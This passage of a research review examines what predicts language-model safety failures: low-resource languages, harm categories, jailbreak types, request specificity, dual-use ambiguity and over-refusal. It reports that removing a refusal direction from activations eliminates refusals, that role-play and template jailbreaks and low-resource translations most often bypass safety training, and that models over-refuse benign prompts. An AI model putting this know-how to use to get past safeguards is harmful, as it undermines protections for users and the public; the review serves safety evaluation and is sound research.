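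The score's direction also affects whether the models refuse. Removing it from the activations reduced refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added at greater strength than in high-resource ones.

This is good evidence that the models represent something relevant, but it's weaker than the paper's title suggests. The harmful requests came from jailbreak benchmarks and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so the score may separate them partly by topic. The score is also taken from activations at the last token of the prompt, which tend to reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a lower score may partly be another measure of the model refusing less.

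Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones, which suggests that the models lose some ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If low-resource languages only lowered all the scores, the models would refuse fewer harmless requests too, as Gemma-2 2B did when requests took the conditional form. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from about 6.5 to 2.0. Yoruba accounts for part of the rise, but without it the models still refused 6.5% of harmless requests in low-resource languages. Some of these refusals may be replies in which the model says it can't understand the request.

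### Repair with a few examples

If the score still separates harmful from harmless requests but is too high or too low, a developer could correct it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues tried this with a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They trained the classifier on harmful and harmless requests in high-resource languages, then added 32 examples of each kind in the target language and reset the classifier's cut-off. The system added the harmfulness direction to the activations when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and removed it when the classifier labelled the request harmless.

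Average refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The odds ratio for failure fell from 9.3 to about 3.5, compared with the untreated models in high-resource languages. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In a separate test of the classifier alone, one or two examples of each kind were often enough to improve it.

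The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. With data from high-resource languages alone, the method helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse than with no intervention. The gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 points, and adding target-language examples widened it to 41.5. Score levels therefore have to be checked separately for each model and language.

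The failures that remained had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had labelled harmful but the model answered even after the researchers added the direction. In Amharic, an extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but the model still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests after the intervention. Resetting a threshold can't fix failures like these. Both explanations seem partly right, in proportions that vary by model and language.

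### How well does resource level predict failure in one language?

A tier average can hide large differences between languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, translated the same kind of requests into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and sent them to Qwen2.5-14B, with English and Yoruba for comparison. She took each language's resource class from an established scale of 0 (least resourced) to 5 (most). The compliance rate below is the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

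| Language | Resource class | First-language speakers | Compliance | Odds ratio vs English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% | 1 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% | 31 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% | 141 |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% | 223 |

Resource class ranks these five languages correctly by failure rate, unlike number of speakers. But the label "low-resource", which Ivanova applies to every language except English, predicts the rates themselves badly. Applying the odds ratio of 14.7 from the smaller Qwen model to the 4.9% failure rate in English gives an expected rate of about 43% in each of the other four languages. That is 18 points too high for Belarusian and 49 points too low for Tajik. A finer scale would predict the rates better, but data from five languages and one model are too limited to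 fit such a scale.

Closeness to a better-resourced language may help, but not always. Qwen handled Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, fairly well. Speakers of Tajik and Persian can largely understand each other, but the larger Qwen model refused only 8.0% of harmful requests in Tajik, while the smaller one refused 67.0% in Persian. Tajik uses Cyrillic instead of the Arabic script, which may stop the model from applying what it learned from Persian. This is only a guess, because the comparison involves two model sizes and two judges.

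Ivanova's measurements inside the model support the missed-harm explanation more than those of Aziz and colleagues do. She scored how tightly harmful and harmless requests cluster into separate groups, with higher scores meaning better separation. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046, almost exactly the reverse of their order by failure rate. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because requests can overlap heavily across thousands of activations and still separate along one well-chosen direction. Adding a refusal direction learned in English was much less effective in the languages where the model failed most. It cut compliance from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

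A language's share of web text may predict failure mainly because it tracks how much a developer trained the model in that language. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages for a related behaviour, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. All six agreed more often in languages that are almost absent from instruction-tuning data than in high-resource ones, by 11 to 36 percentage points. In an intermediate group of low-resource languages, though, two models, Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M, showed practically no gap. Their developers had trained them specifically for some of those languages. Both models agreed much more often in the languages outside that training, and Sarvam-M had the 36-point gap.

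This pattern suggests that developers can prevent the gap in the languages they choose to cover. The gap also seems to extend beyond safety, since Qwen's was 19.8 points on dangerous topics and 18.2 points on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues report that the average number of tokens a model needs per word also predicts the gap. Developers can calculate that average for any language without testing the model's behaviour, so it would be easy to include in a risk model.

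### Does the gap persist in frontier models?

Failure rates appear to differ little between the languages that Anthropic tests, which are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports "minimal differences" between these languages and an overall failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic used the same seven languages for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, but that model's system card combines the results into one figure.

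By Aziz and colleagues' tiers, four of these seven languages are high-resource, three are medium-resource and none is low-resource, so a test limited to them could easily miss a large gap. Gemma-2-9B refused between 88.3% and 97.9% of harmful requests in these languages but only 54.9% in Burmese. If an odds ratio of 9.3 applied to Fable 5.1, its failure rate in a typical low-resource language would rise from 5.33% to about 34% without a system prompt, and from 0.47% to about 4% with the chat site's system prompt. Anthropic's figures don't show whether such an increase occurs.

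Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in low-resource languages in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The direction fits the results from open models, but the numbers are weak evidence. There were only 14 requests per language, so a single reply moves the rate by 7 points. The English requests were blunt, while the others presented the same aims as stories, history or cultural documentation, which could raise the failure rate in any language. The study detected refusals by searching for English phrases, so it would normally count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance unless the reply was very short. Google has since released several newer models.

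The gap between languages is well established in small open models and looks minor in frontier models for widely used languages. It is not yet known whether it persists in frontier models for languages such as Burmese or Tajik. Answering that would require matched requests across languages, a judge whose accuracy has been checked in each language, and separate results for each language from the developer.

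### Translation, judges and comprehension

Poor translation could make a harmful request less clear, so that a model answers a different question. Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate, then translated the results back into English and measured how similar they were to the originals. On a scale of 0 to 100, harmful requests scored 88 to 94 in the low-resource languages and 93 to 96 in the high-resource ones. This difference is too small to explain much of the gap. Thai scored slightly lower than Amharic, yet Qwen refused 81.5% of harmful requests in Thai and 4.4% in Amharic. But back-translation can't show whether a request sounds natural or equally harmful to a native speaker. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, reviewed her translations and was least sure of the Bashkir ones.

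Judges may also be less accurate in the same languages. When people checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels in the six low-resource languages, they agreed with 97% in Swahili but only 88% in Burmese. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labeled the response a refusal and the human didn't, so its errors lower the measured failure rate more often than they raise it. A second judge was tested on four of the six languages. For each model, its average refusal rate for harmful requests was within 4 points of GPT-4o-mini's, so the gap doesn't depend on one judge.

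Results for a single language can depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean, which would be unusually low for languages with their resource levels. With PolyGuard as the judge, both rates were above 95%. A risk model would therefore treat Japanese as a dangerous language for Llama if it were fitted to GPT-4o-mini's labels, but not if it were fitted to PolyGuard's.

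Poor comprehension is probably the most serious problem. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. Many such replies contain nothing harmful, like most of Llama 3 8B's failed answers in Javanese. The odds ratio of 9.3 is therefore for failures to refuse, and the ratio for harmful content must be lower if garbled replies are more common in low-resource languages. If half of the non-refusals in those languages were harmless and all of those in high-resource languages were harmful, the ratio for harmful content would be about 2.8. Ivanova found a smaller gap between compliance and harm in Belarusian, with 24% compliance but only 16% of requests counted as successful attacks.

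Shah and colleagues avoided garbled replies by giving the model two fixed replies instead of having it write its own. One reply agreed with the user and the other disagreed or refused, and they compared the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each. The gap between languages remained, so it can't come only from poor writing. But a model that barely understands a language may still assign a higher probability to one reply for superficial reasons, such as words it shares with the prompt, so the method doesn't rule out poor comprehension.

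Benchmarks translated from English also leave out harms that are specific to a place. IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, covers subjects such as regional separatism and local religious tensions, and native speakers wrote or edited many of its requests. Without any intervention, Qwen refused 6.0% of the benchmark's harmful requests, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. Gemma refused far more of the translated requests in the six low-resource languages, between 54.9% and 86.2%. Part of the reason is that IndoSafety includes less obvious harms, such as privacy leaks and misleading information, so the effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of subject.

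The classifier-based repair raised these rates to between 60% and 89%, but it worked less well on requests about regional sensitivities. Qwen still answered 39.4% of those after the classifier flagged them as harmful, compared with 27.9% across the whole benchmark. Llama answered 49.8%, compared with 37.8%. Gemma's two rates were almost the same.

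## Does the subject of the request predict failure?

A model that refuses to help plan a violent attack may still write a defamatory article. The most detailed recent evidence on such differences comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, in which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models. They sorted harmful requests into eleven types of harm, which they call hazards, and compared how often the models failed on plain requests and on the same requests inside jailbreaks. Failure rates varied widely across hazards for plain requests, but much less for requests inside jailbreaks.

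### Eleven hazards, with and without a jailbreak

The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 for each hazard. The researchers sent each request to the models unchanged, then sent it again transformed by published single-turn jailbreaks. They used twelve jailbreaks but left one out of the analysis because of a limitation in the judge.

The judge is a group of language models that gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2. The first measures how far the reply treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the second how much it helps the user carry it out. A 2 on either score counts as a failure, except for privacy and sexual content, where only the second score applies.

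| Hazard | Failure rate, plain requests | Failure rate, under attack | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
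| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

On plain requests, the odds of failure were 16 times higher for sexual content than for violent crimes. Under attack, the odds for any two hazards differed by a factor of at most 1.7.

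The order of the hazards also changed. The rank correlation between the two columns of failure rates is about 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only eleven hazards, unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least that far from zero more than 10% of the time. So a hazard's failure rate on plain requests is a poor guide to its rank under attack.

Maple and colleagues explain the convergence by noting that a jailbreak can only remove refusals that exist. Models refused nearly all plain requests about violent crimes, so attacks had the most refusals to remove there. Maple and colleagues add that hazards with high failure rates on plain requests had less room to get worse. This second point can't explain much, because even the rate for sexual content could have risen a long way from 20.31%, but it fell.

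### The type of attack and the size of the model

When requests included a jailbreak, the type of jailbreak predicted failure better than the subject did. Role-play and template attacks had an average failure rate of 35.7%, compared with 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. Rates for encoding tricks, direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and small changes to the text were between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the 11.08% rate for plain requests. The odds of failure were about 4.1 times as high for the strongest type of attack as for the weakest.

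Some models may have had low rates because they could not decode the encoded requests, rather than because their safety training was good. GPT-3.5 Turbo had this problem in Wei and colleagues' tests.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Three of the five models that the researchers class as large, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, failed less often under attack than on plain requests. GPT-OSS 120B failed only 3.3 points more often. The three smaller models failed about 21 points more often on average. Since the average increase across all eight models was 7.57 points, the three smaller models account for nearly all of it (3 × 21 = 63, and 8 × 7.57 ≈ 61), and the average change for the five large models must have been close to zero.

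One of those three, Qwen 2.5 7B, may look worse than it should because the researchers had used it to generate one of the attacks and to help choose the settings for others. They found this out after the test.

The large models may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. If so, they would probably also refuse harmless requests in the same form, which the benchmark doesn't test. The models may also have misunderstood some of the transformed requests, or the judge may have misread their replies. We can't tell whether the hazards converged in the large models too, because MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard until it can give reliable margins of error for them.

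### Judge errors and the choice of requests

The judge's measured error rates are inconsistent with the benchmark's results. On 859 human-labelled replies, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. At those error rates, the measured failure rate would be at least 37.9% even if the models never failed, but the observed rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. Correcting them for misclassification would give impossible rates of −59% and −42%.

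The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms in the main test. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge. The researchers got them by applying ten jailbreaks to 15 requests and sending the results to 12 models. Plain requests tend to get clear refusals, which the judge is designed to pass early. Human error probably isn't the main explanation, because nine people agreed well on whether each of 40 replies was a failure (reliability 0.88), although a single person labelled the rest.

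If the false-alarm share depends on the type of reply, it probably differs between hazards. Suppose the judge passes every clear refusal but wrongly flags 40% of other harmless replies. If 95% of the harmless replies about one hazard are clear refusals, the false-alarm share is 2%. If only 60% are, the share is 16%. Models may flatly refuse a request about violence but answer one about self-harm with several paragraphs of support, so self-harm could look riskier than violence even if it isn't.

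False alarms can only raise a rate, so the low rates are the most trustworthy. False alarms can account for at most 1.56% of plain requests about violent crimes but up to 20.31% of those about sexual content, so the true difference between the two subjects may be smaller than the one in the table.

Under attack, false alarms could instead hide real differences. Suppose that, for every hazard, the judge flagged 12% of harmless replies as harmful and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. The observed rates of 14.78% for child sexual exploitation and 22.66% for intellectual property would then correspond to true rates of 3.9% and 14.9%, and the odds ratio would be 4.3 instead of 1.7. Some of the apparent convergence under attack may therefore come from the judge's errors. Measuring this effect would require hand-labelled samples for each hazard, and 15 requests are too few to provide them.

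How the researchers chose the requests also affects the results. They ran about 12,000 candidates through 12 models and kept those that had produced at least two unsafe replies. For each hazard, they took the 75 candidates with the most safe replies, and two people chose 24 short, clear requests from these. This favours requests that a few models fail on, whatever the subject, which probably makes the hazards look more alike than they are in ordinary use. It also means the rates don't estimate how often models fail on a subject in general.

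The plain rates are also based on small numbers. Each hazard has 192 plain replies (24 requests to eight models), so 1.56% is three failures and 3.65% is seven. That difference could easily be due to chance. The difference between three failures and the 39 for sexual content is much less likely to be due to chance, even though each hazard has only 24 requests.

### Trained refusals and added classifiers

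Failure rates in commercial products can also differ by subject because some of the classifiers added to the model cover only certain subjects. Suppose a model fails on 5% of harmful requests about biology and 5% of those about fraud, and a classifier stops 90% of the biology failures. The product would then fail on 0.5% of the biology requests and 5% of the fraud requests. Someone who tested only the product might conclude that safety training works ten times better for biology, when it works equally well for both.

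Anthropic is an unusually clear example because it sells the same model with two levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics in place of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered these safeguards. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

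Safeguard coverage can change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Tests of the product in June and September could therefore give different results for biology even if the model's training had not changed.

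The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows that a system's safeguards can be much stronger for some subjects than for others. The institute's expert testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. For one model, finding one took them about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for requests outside biology. Protection also varied within a single subject, and systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

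Subject seems to matter much more under attack when a developer has built extra defences for it. This may explain why the institute's results seem to conflict with those of MLCommons, in which indiscriminate weapons had a failure rate close to the average under attack. MLCommons tested open-weight models with a fixed set of known attacks. The institute tested complete systems, some of which had monitors built specifically for biological misuse, and measured effort, not failure rates. The institute's times don't show how much of the difference came from classifiers and how much from the model's training.

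OpenAI tests the model without its production safeguards to separate the model's own behavior from the effect of those safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's safety evaluations. In tests that combined images and text, its drop in the hate category was not statistically significant. OpenAI also tests jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half of those prompts come from an attacker model whose attacks OpenAI did not use in training.

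These tests are useful for comparing two models on one subject, but less useful for comparing subjects. OpenAI built its main test set from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, because the models had nearly reached the maximum score on the older tests. A low score for one subject could mean that the company chose harder conversations for it.

### Why some subjects fail more often

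One reason is that developers and testers draw the line in different places. A developer may allow sexual fiction for adults that an outside judge counts as harmful, so a model that writes it is following its training. The line can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content and age-restricted goods for users under 18, and it trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk. According to the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks them in compiled programs, which attackers more often target. A risk model that records only "cybersecurity" as the subject can't distinguish these two cases.

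Developers also put more effort into preventing severe harms, and the AI Security Institute attributes most differences in protection to how much effort and money companies have spent on defences. The institute expects subjects with fewer harmless uses to be easier to defend, because refusing requests about them blocks less legitimate use. A model can refuse every request for sexual material involving children without turning away legitimate users, but refusing everything about chemistry or computer security would make it much less useful.

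The amount of safety data probably matters too, as mismatched generalisation would predict. GPT-6 Astra improved on cyber jailbreaks after OpenAI did extra work on the model's own refusals, but that work included new training techniques, so we can't tell how much more examples helped, if at all. Maple and colleagues had no access to training data, so they couldn't test whether the hazards with low failure rates had more of it.

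The fourth reason is that for some subjects the text itself is harmful. Maple and colleagues put hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content in this group. A hateful post is harmful as soon as it is written, whereas a reply about weapons gets the highest score for helping the user only if it contains specific, usable information. Nearly any model can write an insult, but a model with little knowledge of chemistry may fail to produce such information even when it complies.

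The MLCommons results fit this explanation. On plain requests, the five hazards in which the text itself is the harm had an average failure rate of 16.3%, compared with 6.8% for the other six. Under attack, the averages were 20.5% and 17.1%. Suicide and self-harm is an exception, with a failure rate of 14.06% on plain requests even though it isn't one of the five. The five hazards also tend to be less severe than violent crimes or weapons, so the difference could also reflect the effort developers put into preventing severe harms.

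### Do models represent types of harm separately?

Safety training could also fail more often on some subjects because a model recognises some types of harm better than others. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) looked for signals specific to one type of harm in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 11 categories, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts, each matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one that had a similar topic and sentence form. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

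They calculated a harmfulness direction for each category and a general one from pairs that covered all the categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

category residual = v − (v · g) g

Here v is the category's direction and g is the general direction, scaled to length 1. If g is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (5, 5), then v · g is 7. Subtracting 7g, or (4.2, 5.6), from v leaves a residual of (0.8, −0.6). This residual is at right angles to g, so it contains only what is specific to the category.

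To check whether each residual represents more than a topic, Park and colleagues added it to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most answers to "Certainly" in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect, so they seem to represent mainly topics. The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

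Adding the residuals also made models refuse harmless instructions, but the order of the categories was less consistent, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but led to refusals only 1.0% of the time, while the illegal activity residual raised that share by 5.1 points and led to refusals 7.1% of the time. This is further evidence that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

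Strong signals for a type of harm don't seem to guarantee a low failure rate. Hate and adult content had the strongest specific signals in this study, yet hate and sexual content had some of the highest plain failure rates in the MLCommons benchmark. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different categories and mostly different models, and Park and colleagues didn't measure how often models failed on harmful requests. Still, it suggests that these high rates come more from policy and training than from an inability to recognise the harm.

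Models may have separate signals for different harms but a largely shared mechanism for refusing. Park and colleagues found that adding a category residual at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, and by more than random directions did. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate refusal directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, help with crime, and requests that were merely incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. But whichever direction was strengthened, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose in much the same way. Removing a single safety direction also sharply reduced refusals across the harmful subjects, though many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained.

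A shared mechanism could help explain why the MLCommons hazards converged under attack. If a jailbreak weakens the part of the model that all these refusals depend on, a subject that the model normally refuses almost every time is no longer much safer than the others. Neither study of activations tested this with jailbreaks, which would require measuring the harm and refusal signals for each hazard before and after the same attack.

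## Do specificity and dual-use ambiguity predict failure?

Requests on the same subject can differ in how specific they are and how clearly they are meant to cause harm. A specific request might name a target, include technical detail, ask for a detailed answer or state a purpose. These properties don't all have the same effect, so a risk model shouldn't merge them into one specificity score. The strongest evidence concerns what the answer would have to contain. Many of the test requests are dual-use, so it isn't always clear that answering them is a failure.

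### Named targets

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe the same task, with small changes of wording, but name different proteins. The benign version names a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Across 18 models, the refusal rate was 20.0% for benign requests, 33.6% for borderline requests and 41.8% for dual-use requests. Grok 4.20's rate rose from 3.0% to 81.7%, while Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of all three versions and Llama 3.3 70B refused almost none.

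Models' responses therefore depend on which target a request names. Testing whether naming a target matters in itself would require comparing requests that name a pathogen with requests that don't. The closest evidence comes from *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), which labelled 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct on nine features, including whether the request identified the party it would harm. The paper describes associations with refusal only for other features.

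### Detail in the question and stated purpose

Meguimtsop and Acuna then tested four changes separately. They had a language model rewrite the requests and kept 116 rewrites that changed the chosen feature and preserved the other important ones. Eight models answered the original and rewritten versions. A reply counted as a failure if it gave meaningful help with the misconduct.

| Change to the request | Requests | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Odds ratio for failure |
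|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for it | 32 | 48% | 12% | 0.15 |
| Spell out the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 51% | 35% | 0.52 |
| State the user's personal motive | 39 | 45% | 37% | 0.72 |
| Give better writing as the goal instead of misleading people | 13 | 56% | 59% | 1.14 |

Adding detail to a request by spelling out the hidden facts reduced failures, probably because it made the deception plain. Technical vocabulary increased failures in *SORRY-Bench*, perhaps because it made requests look like professional work. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of two prompts that ask for the same information about pyrotechnics. The model o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that read more like a request for instructions.

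The amount of detail may matter less. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sent 542 biology prompts to 52 models and analysed how their refusals differed. The models differed most in how often they refused. The second-largest difference correlated with how practical the prompt was (0.36), but only weakly with its level of detail (−0.09) or length (0.01). This analysis shows which prompts developers treat differently, so it could miss an effect of detail that all the models share.

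Most tests of stated purposes have found no clear effect. Saying that the goal was better writing raised the failure rate by 3 points, but the test used only 13 requests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.8 points to a rise of 9.6. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) varied only who would benefit from a request. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would help others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference well within chance. These two tests don't support the competing-objectives theory's prediction that requests with a respectable stated purpose produce more failures, but they are too small to rule out a modest effect. Neither test isolated a claim of education or research.

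### What the answer would hand over

Jordan also tested whether refusal depends on what the user would receive. Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks and sent each one to six models. When a model refused a prompt from outside the openly harmful sets, Jordan sent that prompt four more times and kept the prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Two language models then labelled what a fully cooperative answer would give the user, without seeing any replies. The label was "operational" if the answer would be something a person could use, such as a procedure, script or template, and "inert" if it would only be an explanation or opinion.

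The 400 cases each paired a prompt with a model that sometimes refused it, and both labellers called 324 of them operational. For 265 of these, Jordan obtained a usable rewrite that asked for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of these rewrites on all four tries. If rewriting had made no difference, only about 29 would have been answered all four times by chance. The count of 263 treats a reply as a refusal only if both judges called it one. Counting replies that either judge called a refusal lowers it to 257.

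The effect is very large, but it has limits:

- The labels are uncertain. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, while an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model agreed on only 75.9% of 399 borderline cases. The second set may simply have been harder.
- All the requests came from sets that their creators considered benign or controversial, and the models already answered each of them some of the time. The result may not hold for requests that models refuse consistently.
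- There was no control group of paraphrases that still asked for usable material. Rewording alone can reduce refusals, though seldom by this much.

Jordan also reports that 91.7% of the refused prompts with agreed labels were operational. This doesn't establish that models refuse operational requests more often, because the labellers didn't examine the prompts that every model answered.

Weidener and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Even with harmless human proteins, these models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme and 100% of requests to make a protein more stable. Weidener and colleagues had ranked eight kinds of task in advance by how directly someone could act on the output, and refusal rates followed the predicted order in 24 of the 28 pairs. GPT-5.5 behaved differently. Across all three risk levels,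 it refused 97% of requests for data-analysis scripts but only 57% of requests for structure prediction.

Both the misconduct study and Jordan's result suggest that models give less harmful help when the user asks for something less usable. They seem to conflict because refusals in the misconduct study rose when the user asked for a judgement instead of an action, but that rise is probably due to how the judges counted refusals. A model that replies "no, that would be misconduct" has answered the question without helping with the misconduct, and the judges presumably recorded this as a refusal.

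A more direct test would hold the topic fixed and vary only the output. *CyberDualEval* (2026) suits this test because each of its 430 cybersecurity tasks has three phases: explaining a vulnerability, writing code that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit.

### Where the policy draws the line

The judges recorded whether a model gave what the user asked for. An explanation may be harmless, so a model that answers one of Jordan's rewrites hasn't necessarily failed.

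If a user asks about the most effective strategies used by car thieves, a broad overview of commonly known methods is a failure under OpenAI's earlier policy but a correct answer under the policy that replaced it. Under the earlier policy, a model was supposed to refuse any prompt that sought or closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The newer policy, described by Yuan and colleagues, is based on whether the answer would make the crime materially easier, and it permits such an overview.

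Suppose a model receives 100 questions like this one. It refuses 30, answers 60 with a broad overview and answers 10 with detailed instructions. Its failure rate is 70% under the earlier policy and 10% under the later one. The 30 refusals are correct under the earlier policy and over-refusals under the later one.

Other researchers use different criteria. The grading rules in *WildSEEK* (2026) fail any answer that leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal", so some overviews would fail. *Blind Refusal* (2026) counts knowledge as dual-use only if someone could use it to cause harm in a completely different context.

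Where the line is drawn between requests a model should refuse and those it should answer also affects how real models compare. Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dual-use requests minus its refusal rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 scores 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.13. But the dual-use requests describe legitimate research, and a developer might want its model to answer them. On 15 other requests, all plainly harmful, Grok refused every time and Gemini 96% of the time. If these replaced the dual-use requests, Grok would score 0.97 and Gemini 0.92. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the assumption that refusing dual-use research is correct.

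### Errors on both sides of the line

Some harmless requests will look more dangerous than some harmful ones, so no threshold for refusal will sort every request correctly. A model that refuses more readily will comply with fewer harmful requests but will also refuse more harmless ones.

Among the tests of over-refusal, XSTest (2023) has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench (2024) has 80,000 prompts, and its developers found that models with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more. FalseReject (2025) covers 44 categories and includes training data. Jordan ran all of XSTest and selections from the other two, including OR-Bench's hard subset, on six models in August 2026:

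| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models, but all of them still refuse many FalseReject prompts. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since a developer's policy can be stricter than the benchmark's labels. For Opus 5, about three quarters of the over-refusals on OR-Bench-Hard came from a separate classifier, so retraining the model would not remove them. Developers have since released newer models. Anthropic reports over-refusal rates for one of them, Fable 5.1, but they come from the company's own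 test and aren't comparable with these figures.

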